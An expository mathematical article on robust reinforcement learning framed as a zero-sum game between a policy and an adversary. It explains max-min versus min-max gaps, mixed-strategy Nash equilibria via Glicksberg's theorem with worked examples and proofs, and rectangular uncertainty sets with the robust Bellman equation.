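# Mixed-strategy Nash equilibria in robust reinforcement learning

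## Robust training as a game between a policy and an adversary

Reinforcement learning trains a decision rule by trial and error. A program acts in an environment, usually a simulated one, collects numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Robust reinforcement learning deals with the case where the environment in use differs from the one in training. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a walking robot that learned on simulated carpet and may meet ice. The robot's mass may also change, or a sensor may misread. Robust methods prepare for the worst disturbance within a stated limit, usually by letting an imagined opponent choose the disturbance.

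Training then becomes a two-player game. If each player must commit to a single plan, there may be no pair of plans where neither player could gain by switching, and the result can depend on who commits first. One remedy is to let each player choose at random among whole plans. A mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium is a pair of probability distributions over plans, one for each player, such that neither player can gain by changing only its own distribution.

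### Policies and returns

The standard model of the environment is the Markov decision process. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each such transition, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

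A policy is a complete plan for choosing actions. In its most general form it is history-dependent: it takes in every state and action so far and returns a probability distribution over the next action. A stationary policy looks only at the current state. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same circumstances, while a stochastic policy draws a fresh random action at each step. The score is the expected discounted return, the average of

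r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Without an opponent, the choice among kinds of policy hardly matters: every process with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy that is both stationary and deterministic.

The game adds an adversary as a second player. In the notation of *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* (Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues, 2020), the protagonist picks a policy θ, the adversary picks a policy ω, and J(θ, ω) is the expected discounted return when they play against each other. The protagonist tries to maximize J and the adversary tries to minimize it, so the game is zero-sum. In practice, θ and ω are the weights of neural networks. A single θ is a pure strategy even if the policy it describes is stochastic. A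 mixed strategy is a probability distribution over values of θ. The protagonist draws one θ from this distribution before play and keeps it throughout.

### What the adversary controls

Researchers have given the adversary quite different powers. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a benchmark for robust methods, sorts these powers by whether the adversary disturbs the agent's observations, the agent's actions or the environment.

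Pinto and colleagues train an adversary to apply forces to chosen points of a simulated robot, such as the foot of a one-legged hopper or both feet of a walker. The adversary learns where these forces harm the robot's performance. The rationale is that an error in the simulator, such as too little friction, acts much like an extra force.

An adversary can also alter the agent's action. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, study two versions. In one, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability α. In the other, the environment receives the weighted average (1 − α)a + αb, where a is the agent's action and b the adversary's. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a model in which the adversary adds a perturbation to the agent's action, with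 a limit on the size of each component.

In a robust Markov decision process, the adversary chooses the transition rule from a set of plausible rules called the uncertainty set. A designer might build this set from confidence intervals around transition frequencies in past data.

The last kind of adversary falsifies what the agent observes. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) lets the adversary replace the true state with a nearby false one, much as a GPS error might misplace a car. The environment still evolves from the true state, so a car that steers by the false position can hit a wall.

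All these models need a limit on the adversary's strength, since an adversary with unlimited force can make any task impossible. They also differ in when the adversary acts. The pushing adversary sees the current state and acts at every step, while the adversary in Grand-Clément's basic model picks one transition rule before play starts and cannot revise it.

An example from Grand-Clément shows how much the kind of policy matters against an adversary. From a starting state, one action leads to a good state with a reward of 1 and the other to a bad state with a reward of 0. Both states lead back to the start. The adversary decides beforehand which action leads to which state. A policy that always takes the same action earns nothing in the worst case, because the adversary makes that action lead to the bad state. With γ = 0.9, a policy that flips a fair coin on every visit guarantees an expected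 return of about 2.37. A history-dependent policy can flip the coin on the first visit, observe which state follows, and from then on take the action that leads to the good state. This guarantees about 4.29, which is the most any policy can guarantee because the first choice is always a guess.

### Who commits first

If the protagonist commits first and the adversary replies knowing that choice, the protagonist can secure the max-min value, max_θ min_ω J(θ, ω). If the adversary commits first, it can limit the protagonist to the min-max value, min_ω max_θ J(θ, ω).

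The max-min value never exceeds the min-max value. To prove it, take any θ₁ and any ω₁. Then

min over ω of J(θ₁, ω) ≤ J(θ₁, ω₁) ≤ max over θ of J(θ, ω₁).

The left end does not depend on ω₁, and the right end does not depend on θ₁. The inequality therefore still holds when θ₁ is chosen to maximize the left end and ω₁ to minimize the right end, so the max-min value is at most the min-max value. (If no maximum or minimum exists, the same argument works with suprema and infima.) This means that moving second is never a disadvantage, because the second player can respond to the first player's choice.

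In Grand-Clément's example, the protagonist guarantees 4.29 when it commits first. If the adversary had to reveal the transition rule first, the protagonist would reach the good state in every round and collect about 4.74. The difference of 0.45 comes from the one guess the protagonist must make without knowing the transition rule.

### What it means for the problem to be well posed

A robust training problem can be well posed in several senses, which are easy to confuse.

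The weakest requirement is that a best guaranteed policy exists, meaning some θ whose worst-case return is at least as high as that of any other policy. Grand-Clément proves this for robust Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions, for any uncertainty set. The return varies continuously with the policy. Taking the worst case over many transition rules can break that continuity, but if a sequence of policies converges, the worst-case return of the limit is still never below the limit of their worst-case returns. The set of all history-dependent policies is compact, which here means that every sequence in it has a subsequence converging to a policy in the set. If the worst-case returns of the sequence approach the best possible value, the limit of that subsequence attains it.

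In this result, "best" means best for a given distribution over starting states. Zhang and colleagues construct a case with false observations in which no stationary policy is best from every starting state at once, because protecting one state means doing worse at another.

A stronger demand is that the order of commitment does not matter, so that max-min equals min-max. The common number is then the value of the game. Stronger still is the existence of a saddle point, a pair (θ₀, ω₀) with

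J(θ, ω₀) ≤ J(θ₀, ω₀) ≤ J(θ₀, ω) for every θ and every ω.

The protagonist cannot raise the return by changing θ₀ alone, and the adversary cannot lower it by changing ω₀ alone, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium in a zero-sum game.

If (θ₀, ω₀) is a saddle point, then the game has a value and θ₀ is a best guaranteed policy. The left inequality puts the min-max value at or below J(θ₀, ω₀), and the right inequality puts the max-min value at or above it. Since max-min never exceeds min-max, all three are equal. Conversely, if the game has a value and each side has a choice that attains it, those two choices form a saddle point. A game can have a value without having a saddle point. For example, if the protagonist picks any number strictly between 0 and 1 and receives that number whatever the adversary does, the value is 1 in either order of play, but no choice attains it.

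Work on robust training often assumes that max-min equals min-max or that a Nash equilibrium exists. Pinto and colleagues write the equality for their game and cite earlier theorems in support. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) starts from a game with finitely many states and actions, which always has a Nash equilibrium. These guarantees apply when players may use any stochastic policy. Tessler and colleagues give a version for continuous actions, assuming finitely many states, compact action sets, and rewards and transitions that vary continuously with the actions. They also point out that the equality can fail among deterministic policies. A neural network that outputs one action per state, or a distribution from a restricted family, can represent only some of the policies the theorems cover, so the equality needs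 a separate argument for such networks.

### A game with a gap

The following game is small enough to solve completely. The protagonist picks a number θ between −1 and 1, the adversary picks a number ω in the same range, and the return is

J(θ, ω) = (θ − ω)².

The protagonist wants to be far from the adversary, and the adversary wants to be close.

If the protagonist commits to any θ, the adversary can copy it and make the return 0, so the max-min value is 0. If the adversary commits to ω, the protagonist chooses the farther end of the interval and gets (1 + |ω|)². The adversary minimizes this return by choosing the midpoint, ω = 0, so the min-max value is 1. Because the two values differ, the game has no saddle point in pure strategies. Every θ guarantees the protagonist the same return of 0, so every θ is trivially a best guaranteed choice.

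Now let the protagonist play −1 or +1 with equal probability. Against a given ω the expected return is

½(−1 − ω)² + ½(1 − ω)² = 1 + ω².

The adversary's best reply to the coin flip is ω = 0, which gives the protagonist an expected return of 1. Against ω = 0, the protagonist's return is θ², which is at most 1 and equals 1 only at θ = ±1. Neither side can gain by changing its strategy, so the coin flip and ω = 0 form a saddle point, and the game now has value 1.

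It is the only one. Let the protagonist draw θ from a distribution with mean m and variance V, and let the adversary draw ω independently from a distribution with mean n and variance W. Expanding the square gives

expected return = V + W + (m − n)².

The adversary can respond to any protagonist distribution with the single number m, which removes the last two terms. The protagonist's guarantee is therefore V, the variance of its own distribution. V cannot exceed 1 because θ² never exceeds 1 on this interval, and it equals 1 only if the mean is 0 and all the probability is on −1 and +1, which is the fair coin. The protagonist can always respond with whichever endpoint is farther from n, so the adversary's cap is W + (1 + |n|)². This equals 1 only if n and W are both 0, which means the adversary always plays the midpoint. At any saddle point both players must attain the game's value of 1, so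 the fair coin and the midpoint form the only saddle point.

The formula also shows why only the protagonist randomises here. Variance in either player's strategy raises the return, so the protagonist does best with as much variance as the interval allows and the adversary does best with none.

Each player has infinitely many choices, but the solution uses only three, two for the protagonist and one for the adversary. *Solving Infinite-Player Games with Player-to-Strategy Networks* (2025) states Glicksberg's 1952 theorem for compact strategy sets and continuous payoffs. The theorem guarantees that this game has a mixed equilibrium but does not limit how many choices the equilibrium needs. The number is small here because the payoff is quadratic and so depends on each distribution only through its mean and variance.

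Tessler and colleagues use nearly the same game as an example in robust training, for the adversary that blends its action into the agent's. There is one state, the reward is the square of the executed action, and the return is ((1 − α)a + αb)², where the agent's action a and the adversary's action b lie between −1 and 1. Setting α = ½ and writing θ for a and ω for −b turns this into (θ − ω)²/4. For α up to ½, the best single action guarantees (1 − 2α)², while choosing −1 or +1 with equal probability guarantees an expected return of (1 − α)², which is also the min-max value. Even with a weak adversary at α = 0.1, the setting that Kamalaruban and colleagues use in their experiments, the best single action guarantees only 0.64, compared with 0.81 for the mixed strategy.

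Their other adversary, which replaces the action outright with probability α, creates no gap. The expected reward in the one-state example becomes (1 − α)a² + αb², where each player controls a separate term. The protagonist's best action is then the same whatever the adversary does, and neither player gains by randomizing. Tessler and colleagues prove that with a replacing adversary, deterministic stationary policies always suffice and the order of commitment never matters. Whether a training problem has a gap therefore depends on how the disturbance enters, and can differ even between models that sound almost alike.

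### One coin or many

The coin flip helps the protagonist only while its outcome is hidden from the adversary. In the interval game, the protagonist can announce that it will play −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the adversary still has no better reply than playing 0. *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory* states that, in finite games, revealing one's mixed strategy first is no disadvantage, and the other player can then reply optimally without randomising. But if the adversary learns that the coin came up +1, it plays +1 and the return falls back to 0.

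Choosing a policy by coin flip is equivalent to choosing an action by coin flip in a one-move game, but not over many steps. Suppose the players repeat the interval game indefinitely with γ = 0.9, and the adversary can see past actions. A protagonist that flips a coin at every step gets an expected reward of 1 each time, for a discounted total of 10. If it instead flips once and then plays −1 forever or +1 forever, its first move reveals all its later ones. The adversary copies it from the second step on, so the expected total is 1.

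If the adversary must instead fix one number for the whole episode, flipping the coin once and flipping it repeatedly give the same expected return against any number it chooses, but the risk differs. Against ω = 0.5, the expected total is 12.5 in both cases. With a single flip, each episode is worth either 2.5 or 22.5, with an average of 12.5, whereas repeated flips even out within each episode.

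It also matters whether the adversary randomises once or on every round. In Grand-Clément's example with the good and bad states, if the adversary flips a coin once to decide which action is good, the protagonist guesses on the first round, learns the answer, and earns 4.29. In this example, that equals the protagonist's guarantee, so the adversary's randomising closes the gap. If the rules let the adversary flip again on every round, the protagonist can't learn from earlier rounds which action is good, and every policy earns 2.37.

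A policy with memory can imitate a single coin flip at the start of an episode by randomising its first move and basing its later moves on the result. More generally, by Kuhn's theorem, of which Grand-Clément gives a variant for decision processes, a player who remembers the full history loses nothing by randomising step by step. A stationary policy cannot imitate the single flip because it keeps no record of its earlier moves. Most policies in deep reinforcement learning are stationary, so for them it matters whether the randomisation happens once per episode or at every step.

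There are three main answers to the gap between max-min and min-max. One is to mix over policies, with a single draw before play, as Kamalaruban and colleagues do when they search for distributions over θ and ω instead of a single value of each. Another is to randomise actions within one stochastic policy. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) defends this for some rectangular uncertainty sets, in which the adversary chooses independently at each state. It argues that if the adversary must commit before seeing the action, the two sides are playing matching pennies, where any predictable player loses. The third is to accept the order of play. If the adversary really does move second, the protagonist can look for the best single choice under that rule. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (2019) notes that such a choice always exists when the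 payoff is continuous and the choices form a compact set, even if the game has no saddle point.

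## The case for choosing a distribution over policies

The idea of letting each player choose a distribution over whole networks came to robust reinforcement learning from generative adversarial networks. In these systems, a generator network produces artificial images, and a discriminator network is trained to give real images higher scores than artificial ones. The usual goal of training is an equilibrium between one generator and one discriminator. Hsieh, Liu and Cevher (2018), in *Finding Mixed Nash Equilibria of Generative Adversarial Networks*, objected that such an equilibrium might not exist or might be degenerate, and that known algorithms could not reliably reach it. They proposed optimising over probability distributions on each network's weights instead.

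The mixed-strategy formulation for neural networks is modeled on the finite game, where a payoff matrix A lists the outcome for every pair of choices. If one player chooses columns with probabilities p and the other chooses rows with probabilities q, the expected payoff is qᵀAp. With neural networks, there is a row for every possible discriminator and a column for every possible generator, so A has infinitely many of both. Probability measures therefore replace p and q, and an integral replaces the sum. The expected payoff is still linear in each player's distribution.

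Kamalaruban and colleagues applied the same step to robust training. In place of max_θ min_ω J(θ, ω), they pose the problem

max over p of min over q of F(p, q), where F(p, q) is the average of J(θ, ω) when θ is drawn from p and ω independently from q.

J can have many peaks and valleys as a function of the weights, but F is always linear in p for a fixed q. If p is a 30:70 blend of two other distributions, its expected return is the same blend of theirs. The drawback is that each player now chooses from an infinite-dimensional set.

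The original choices remain available, because a distribution can put all its probability on one policy. The protagonist therefore cannot lose by the change. An adversary that replies to a known p gains nothing by randomising either, since an average over several replies is never lower than the best of them. The same reasoning applies with the roles exchanged, so if the mixed game has a value v,

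max_θ min_ω J(θ, ω) ≤ v ≤ min_ω max_θ J(θ, ω).

In the interval game, where the return is (θ − ω)², these three numbers are 0, 1 and 1.

*A mean-field analysis of two-player zero-sum games* (Domingo-Enrich, Jelassi and colleagues, 2021) makes the most direct argument based on whether equilibria exist. Equilibria in single strategies need strong conditions that practical problems seldom meet, but mixed equilibria exist whenever the strategy sets are compact and the payoff is continuous.

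Kamalaruban and colleagues add an argument about training. In their example, the protagonist's return is θ²ω² − θω, with θ and ω both between −2 and 2. The game has a pure-strategy equilibrium at (0, 0), but both gradients also vanish wherever θω = 0.5. At θ = 1 and ω = 0.5, the protagonist's return is −0.25, the lowest possible against that ω, and switching to θ = −2 would raise it to 2. They prove that if one player follows its gradient up and the other follows its gradient down, starting from θω above 0.5, the pair settles on this curve of false solutions. Their method adds random noise to the updates (Langevin sampling), which moves the pair off the curve on average. They intend the examples to show that training becomes more stable, and they leave open whether a mixed equilibrium is a more meaningful goal than a pure one.

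### Mixtures in neighbouring problems

Research on planning under uncertainty has also led to mixtures of policies. *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2023) treats a finite game in which one player picks a deterministic policy and the other picks one of a set of sampled models. With 4 actions and 20 states, there are 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, deterministic policies. This number is large but finite, so the classical theorem for finite games guarantees a mixed equilibrium.

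Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security*, plan ranger patrols against poachers. Nature, as the adversary, sets uncertain parameters such as how attractive each square kilometre is to poachers. The payoff is regret, the amount by which a patrol policy falls short of the best policy for those parameters. The rangers may randomize over patrol policies, and nature over parameter values. Unlike many who cite the existence theorem, Xu and colleagues check its conditions for their model. Each uncertain parameter lies in a closed interval, and the return is a composition of continuous operations. They treat the patrol policies only briefly, though these need more care than a finite list of numbers because each policy assigns an action to each of infinitely many states.

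*Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (2024) uses mixed policies to prove that an equilibrium exists in robust problems where the agent sees only part of the state. It then shows separately that mixed and stochastic policies produce the same distributions over paths, so in this setting mixtures are a convenient way to find an equilibrium that stochastic policies can also reach.

### What Glicksberg proved

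The theorem behind all this comes from Glicksberg (1952), in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, a five-page paper written at the RAND Corporation. In modern wording it runs:

Let A₁, …, Aₙ be non-empty compact Hausdorff spaces, one for each of n players. Let each player's payoff be a continuous real-valued function on A₁ × … × Aₙ. Then there are mixed strategies f₁, …, fₙ such that no player can raise its expected payoff by changing only its own strategy.

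In a Hausdorff space, any two different points have neighbourhoods that do not overlap, and every metric space is Hausdorff. A mixed strategy here is a regular probability measure on the player's set, and on a compact metric space every Borel probability measure is regular. The theorem applies to a game between two neural networks if each network's weights range over a closed and bounded set in finite-dimensional Euclidean space and J is continuous in both sets of weights together. It does not require J to be concave in θ or convex in ω.

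In a two-player zero-sum game the equilibrium is a saddle point of F, so the mixed game has a value:

max over p of min over q of F(p, q) = min over q of max over p of F(p, q).

Glicksberg presents this as an immediate consequence. Another consequence is that an equilibrium still exists if the rules restrict a player to a nonempty, closed, convex set of mixed strategies. For example, a designer could let the adversary push hard occasionally but cap the average size of its push.

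John von Neumann had proved the equality for finite zero-sum games in 1928. In 1941 Shizuo Kakutani published a fixed-point theorem for maps that send each point to a set of points, and derived von Neumann's result from it. John Nash used fixed points in 1950 to show that finite games with any number of players have mixed equilibria, whether or not they are zero-sum. Kakutani's theorem covered only finite-dimensional spaces, but the probability measures on an infinite set form an infinite-dimensional space. Glicksberg extended the theorem to such spaces, and Ky Fan published the same extension in the same year.

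*Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) also applies the fixed-point theorem to robust games with infinitely many states. Earlier work needed only Kakutani's version because the states were finite. The paper finds an equilibrium in a one-step game and then extends it recursively to the whole sequence of moves.

### The proof by a fixed point

Glicksberg's fixed-point theorem concerns a convex compact set S and a map Φ that assigns to each point x of S a non-empty convex subset Φ(x) of S. The map must have a closed graph. In a metric space this means that if xₖ converges to x, and points yₖ taken from Φ(xₖ) converge to y, then y belongs to Φ(x). Under these conditions some point x belongs to its own set Φ(x). (S must lie in a locally convex Hausdorff space, a technical condition that spaces of measures satisfy.)

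To apply the theorem to a zero-sum game, we let S be the set of all pairs (p, q), where p is a probability measure on the protagonist's compact policy set Θ and q is a probability measure on the adversary's compact policy set Ω. S is convex because a mixture of two probability measures is also a probability measure.

The set of probability measures on Θ is compact under weak convergence, which means that pₖ converges to p when the average of every bounded continuous function under pₖ converges to its average under p. For example, a sequence of players who always choose 1, then always ½, then always ⅓, and so on converges weakly to a player who always chooses 0. To find a convergent subsequence of any sequence pₖ, we can cut Θ into finitely many small cells. The probabilities that the measures pₖ give to these cells are between 0 and 1, so they all converge along some subsequence. We repeat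 this with finer and finer cells, each time choosing a subsequence of the previous one, and take the diagonal subsequence. A continuous function on a compact set is nearly constant on small cells, so its averages converge too, and their limits define a probability measure on Θ. If Θ were the whole real line, this could fail. For example, a sequence of players who always choose 1, then always 2, then always 3, and so on has no convergent subsequence.

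F must also be continuous when p and q change together. A finite sum of products a₁(θ)b₁(ω) + … + aₘ(θ)bₘ(ω), with every factor continuous, can approximate J to within any ε > 0 everywhere. The expected value of each product is the average of aᵢ under p times the average of bᵢ under q, and both averages converge when pₖ converges to p and qₖ to q. The expected value of the sum therefore converges to its value under p and q. Replacing J by the sum changes any expectation by at most ε, and because ε is arbitrary, F(pₖ, qₖ) converges to F(p, q).

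Now let Φ(p, q) be the set of all pairs (p′, q′) in which p′ is a best response to q and q′ is a best response to p. This map meets the theorem's conditions:

- A best response exists because F is continuous and the set of measures is compact.
- A blend of two best responses is also a best response, because F is linear in each player's distribution. The set is therefore convex.
- The graph is closed. If p′ₖ is a best response to qₖ, then F(p′ₖ, qₖ) ≥ F(r, qₖ) for every measure r on Θ. When p′ₖ converges to p′ and qₖ to q, continuity carries the inequality over to the limit, so p′ is a best response to q. The adversary's side works in the same way.

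The theorem then gives a pair (p\*, q\*) that belongs to Φ(p\*, q\*). Each member of the pair is a best response to the other, so the pair is by definition an equilibrium.

The interval game shows where this argument fails for single policies. The protagonist's only best responses to ω = 0 are θ = −1 and θ = +1, so the set of best responses is not convex. When the protagonist can mix policies, every mixture of −1 and +1 is a best response to ω = 0. The fair coin is one of these mixtures, so the game's saddle point, which pairs the fair coin with ω = 0, is a fixed point of Φ.

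Glicksberg proves the fixed-point theorem by reducing it to Kakutani's. Because S is compact, for any given tolerance it contains finitely many points such that every point of S lies within the tolerance of one of them. The convex hull of these points, which is the set of all their weighted averages, is finite-dimensional. Glicksberg replaces Φ(x) with the points of this hull that lie within the tolerance of Φ(x), and Kakutani's theorem then gives an x within the tolerance of its own set Φ(x). As the tolerance shrinks to zero, these approximate fixed points accumulate around some point of S, which is an exact fixed point because the graph of Φ is closed.

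### The proof by finer and finer grids

For zero-sum games, a more concrete proof uses only von Neumann's theorem for finite games. Suppose J is Lipschitz in each player's parameters, with constant L. Choose a finite grid in Θ such that every θ lies within δ of a grid point, and do the same in Ω.

The game restricted to the grids is an ordinary matrix game, so it has a value v_δ and optimal mixed strategies p_δ and q_δ. A linear program can find these by maximising v over the probabilities pᵢ, subject to Σᵢ pᵢJ(θᵢ, ωⱼ) ≥ v for every grid point ωⱼ.

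Suppose the adversary now leaves the grid and plays some other ω. The nearest grid point is at most δ away, and p_δ earns at least v_δ against it, so p_δ earns at least v_δ − Lδ against ω. By the same argument, no θ earns more than v_δ + Lδ against q_δ. Therefore

v_δ − Lδ ≤ max-min value of the mixed game ≤ min-max value of the mixed game ≤ v_δ + Lδ.

(Until we have shown that optimal strategies exist, "max" and "min" mean supremum and infimum.) The two values differ by at most 2Lδ for every δ, so they are equal. By compactness, p_δ and q_δ converge weakly along a subsequence as the grids become finer, and their limits form a saddle point because F is continuous. The proof also works if J is continuous but not Lipschitz, because a continuous function on a compact set is uniformly continuous, so we can replace Lδ with a quantity that shrinks to zero with δ.

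In the interval game, L is 4. On the grid −1, −⅓, ⅓, 1, δ is ⅓ and the adversary cannot play 0. Its best strategy is to play −⅓ and ⅓ with equal probability. The protagonist still plays −1 and +1 with equal probability, and the value of the matrix game is 1 + 1/9. The error is 1/9, far below the bound Lδ = 4/3. With any even number of equally spaced points that include both ends, the value is 1 + δ², and the adversary plays −δ and +δ with equal probability. As δ shrinks, this mixed strategy converges weakly to always playing 0, the true equilibrium strategy, so the adversary's randomising is a product of the grid.

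The same construction gives an algorithm, but it is practical only for very small problems. If each player has ten parameters between −1 and 1, and δ = 0.1 with distance measured by the largest difference in any one parameter, then each parameter needs ten grid values. That makes 10¹⁰ points per player and a payoff table with 10²⁰ entries. Each entry is an expected return, which in practice requires simulation to estimate. Each additional parameter multiplies the number of points by ten, and the neural networks used for control have thousands of parameters.

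### Why the return is continuous

Both proofs assume that J is continuous. For policies described by finitely many parameters, this follows from fairly mild conditions on the environment.

Take finitely many states and actions first, and let every reward lie between −R and R. Cut the return off after T steps. The truncated return J_T is a finite sum over possible trajectories. Each term multiplies the probabilities of the starting state, the actions and the transitions along one trajectory by the discounted rewards collected on it. If the action probabilities vary continuously with θ and ω, so does J_T. (If the adversary chooses transitions or rewards instead of actions, they must vary continuously with ω.) The part cut off is small:

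|J(θ, ω) − J_T(θ, ω)| ≤ γᵀR + γᵀ⁺¹R + … = γᵀR/(1 − γ).

This bound is the same for every θ and ω. We can keep the change in J below any given amount by first choosing T large enough that the tail hardly matters, and then moving the parameters so little that J_T hardly changes. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the tail after 100 steps is below 0.0003. With γ = 0.99, the same accuracy takes about 1,280 steps.

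With continuous states and actions, the sum over trajectories becomes an integral. The expected return is still continuous in the players' parameters if the reward is bounded and continuous in the state and both actions, the distribution of the next state varies weakly continuously with the state and actions, and each player's distribution over actions varies weakly continuously with the state and that player's own parameters. The proof is by induction on the number of steps. The expected return over zero steps is 0. If the expected return over k steps is continuous in the state and the parameters, so is the expected return over k + 1 steps, because it is the average of the immediate reward plus γ times the k-step return from the next state. The tail bound extends this to the infinite horizon as before.

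Common policy networks meet the condition on policies. A network with continuous activation functions may output a single action, the mean and spread of a normal distribution, or, through a softmax, a probability for each of finitely many actions. In each case, the distribution of actions varies continuously with the weights. The environment is more likely to violate continuity, for instance when a tiny change in a robot's position determines whether an episode ends. The theorem also requires the weights to stay in a closed and bounded set.

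A similar calculation gives a Lipschitz constant for the grid proof. With finitely many actions, suppose that moving θ by a distance d changes the action probabilities in any state by at most ℓd, adding up the absolute changes over all actions. Now change the protagonist's policy at one step only. From that step on, the expected return is at most R/(1 − γ) in size, so the change at step t alters the total by at most γᵗℓdR/(1 − γ). Changing the policy at every step, one after another, alters it by at most

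ℓdR/(1 − γ)².

L can therefore be ℓR/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 for ℓ = R = 1 and γ = 0.99. Returns then lie between −100 and 100. Guaranteeing an error of at most 1 requires δ = 0.0001, which increases the grid for ten parameters from 10¹⁰ to 10⁴⁰ points. Lδ is a worst-case bound, and the error in a particular game may be much smaller, as it was in the interval game.

### What existence does not provide

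A game may have many equilibria. For the return θ²ω² − θω, Kamalaruban and colleagues give (0, 0) as both the pure and the mixed equilibrium. But a fair coin between θ = −1 and θ = +1, paired with ω = 0, is also an equilibrium. Against ω = 0 the protagonist earns 0 whatever it does, and against the coin the adversary's choice of ω yields an average return of ω², which is never below 0. Any other distribution over θ with mean 0 also works. Having many equilibria does little harm in a zero-sum game, because they all have the same value and each player can use its part of any one of them without knowing which one its opponent is using. However, the resulting policies can earn quite different returns against an opponent that does not play its equilibrium strategy. Against ω = 1, always playing θ = 0 earns 0, while the coin earns an average of 1.

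The theorem also doesn't limit how many policies the mixture needs. Some equilibrium uses only finitely many choices if the payoff is a polynomial or, more generally, a finite sum of products of continuous functions that each depend on one player's choice. Other payoffs may require infinitely many. In one game on the unit interval, the only equilibrium has both players draw from the Cantor distribution, which spreads its probability over infinitely many points and gives none of them positive probability. A protagonist that can store only a few networks may then have to approximate the equilibrium.

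The fixed-point proof gives no practical method for finding an equilibrium. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues warn that finding one is hard in the worst case even for finite two-player games, but the result they cite concerns games in general, where one player's gain need not be the other's loss. Linear programming solves finite zero-sum games in time polynomial in the size of the game, as Xu and colleagues point out. In robust training, however, a grid over the weights of a network is far too large to write down. Practical methods, such as mirror descent over distributions and Langevin sampling, are designed to avoid the grid.

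Finally, the theorem does not establish that max-min equals min-max for single policies, though the two claims are easy to confuse. In *DUEL*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a vision-language model against each other, one writing true and false claims about an image and the other checking them. They assume compact parameter sets and a continuous payoff V, and correctly conclude from Glicksberg's theorem that a mixed equilibrium exists. In their proof, they then state that max_θ min_φ V(θ, φ) = min_φ max_θ V(θ, φ), where θ and φ are single settings of the two models' parameters. This equality doesn't follow from their assumptions, because the interval game also has compact strategy sets and a continuous payoff, but its max-min and min-max differ.

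## The case for randomising actions instead of policies

In a large class of robust problems, one stochastic policy and one transition rule form an equilibrium. This pair is a saddle point, so max-min equals min-max and neither side needs a distribution over policies. The main condition is that the adversary can choose its disturbance separately in each state.

The idea goes back to Lloyd Shapley, who introduced stochastic games in 1953. In these games, two players act at every step, and their joint actions determine the reward and the probability of each next state. Shapley proved that a discounted zero-sum stochastic game has a value, and that each player has an optimal strategy that depends only on the current state. Satia and Lave studied decision processes with uncertain transitions in 1973 and noticed their resemblance to Shapley's games. Modern work dates mostly from 2005, when Iyengar,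 and Nilim and El Ghaoui in a separate paper, showed how to compute robust policies if the adversary chooses transition probabilities separately for each state and action. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) covered the case where the adversary chooses separately for each state but not for each action. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018) note in *Robust Markov Decision Process* that a deterministic policy is enough in the 2005 setting, but the 2013 setting may require a stochastic one.

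### Two kinds of rectangular set

A transition rule is a table with one row for each state-action pair, and each row is a probability distribution over next states. In an sa-rectangular uncertainty set, the adversary picks each row independently from a list P(s, a) of permitted rows. In an s-rectangular set, the adversary picks a block of rows for each state, with one row per action, from a list P(s) of permitted blocks. The adversary still picks independently across states, but the rows within a block may depend on each other. Every sa-rectangular set is therefore also s-rectangular.

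Suppose past data suggest that two actions each succeed with probability 0.8, and success gives a reward of 1. If the adversary may lower each probability by up to 0.2, the uncertainty set is sa-rectangular, and every policy guarantees an expected reward of 0.6. If the adversary may lower the two probabilities by a total of 0.2, the set is only s-rectangular. A fixed action still guarantees only 0.6, because the adversary can apply the full reduction to that action. Choosing between the actions with a fair coin guarantees 0.7, because any reduction to one action's probability matters only when the coin picks that action, which happens half the time.

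### The robust Bellman equation

In an ordinary decision process, the Bellman equation sets the value of a state equal to the best available total of immediate reward and discounted future value. Let v(s) be a candidate value for each state s, and let p be a distribution over next states. Write

G(s, a, p) = Σ over s′ of p(s′)[r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′)]

for the expected total after action a. With an sa-rectangular set, the robust equation is

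v(s) = max over actions a of min over p in P(s, a) of G(s, a, p).

With an s-rectangular set, the protagonist chooses a distribution π over actions and the adversary chooses a whole block of rows, with pₐ as the row for action a:

v(s) = max over π of min over blocks in P(s) of Σₐ π(a)G(s, a, pₐ).

Both equations have exactly one solution. Suppose two candidates v and w differ by at most d in every state. For any fixed choices by the two players, the right-hand sides then differ by at most γd, because the rewards are the same and γ multiplies the future values. Taking the minimum and then the maximum cannot push this difference above γd. The right-hand side is therefore a contraction, meaning that each application shrinks the distance between two candidates by at least the factor γ. Robust value iteration applies it repeatedly, and from any starting v it converges to the same limit v\*, which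 solves the equation.

### From one state to the whole process

A minimax theorem cannot simply be applied to the return J of the whole process. Sion's theorem, which extends von Neumann's, requires J to be at least quasi-concave in the policy, meaning that averaging the action probabilities of two policies never gives a lower return than the worse of the two. A small example shows that J can violate this condition even without an adversary.

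Let the discount factor γ be ½. In the starting state, the protagonist can stop and collect 1, or continue to a second state where a good action pays 2, a bad one pays 0, and the process then ends. One policy stops, for a return of 1, but would play the bad action if it reached the second state. Another policy continues and plays the good action, which also returns ½ × 2 = 1. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that flips a coin in each state. Its expected return is 0.75, because it sometimes continues and then plays the bad action. Drawing one of the two policies before play and keeping it throughout would still return 1. The expected return is therefore linear in the probabilities of a mixture over policies, but not in the action probabilities of a single policy.

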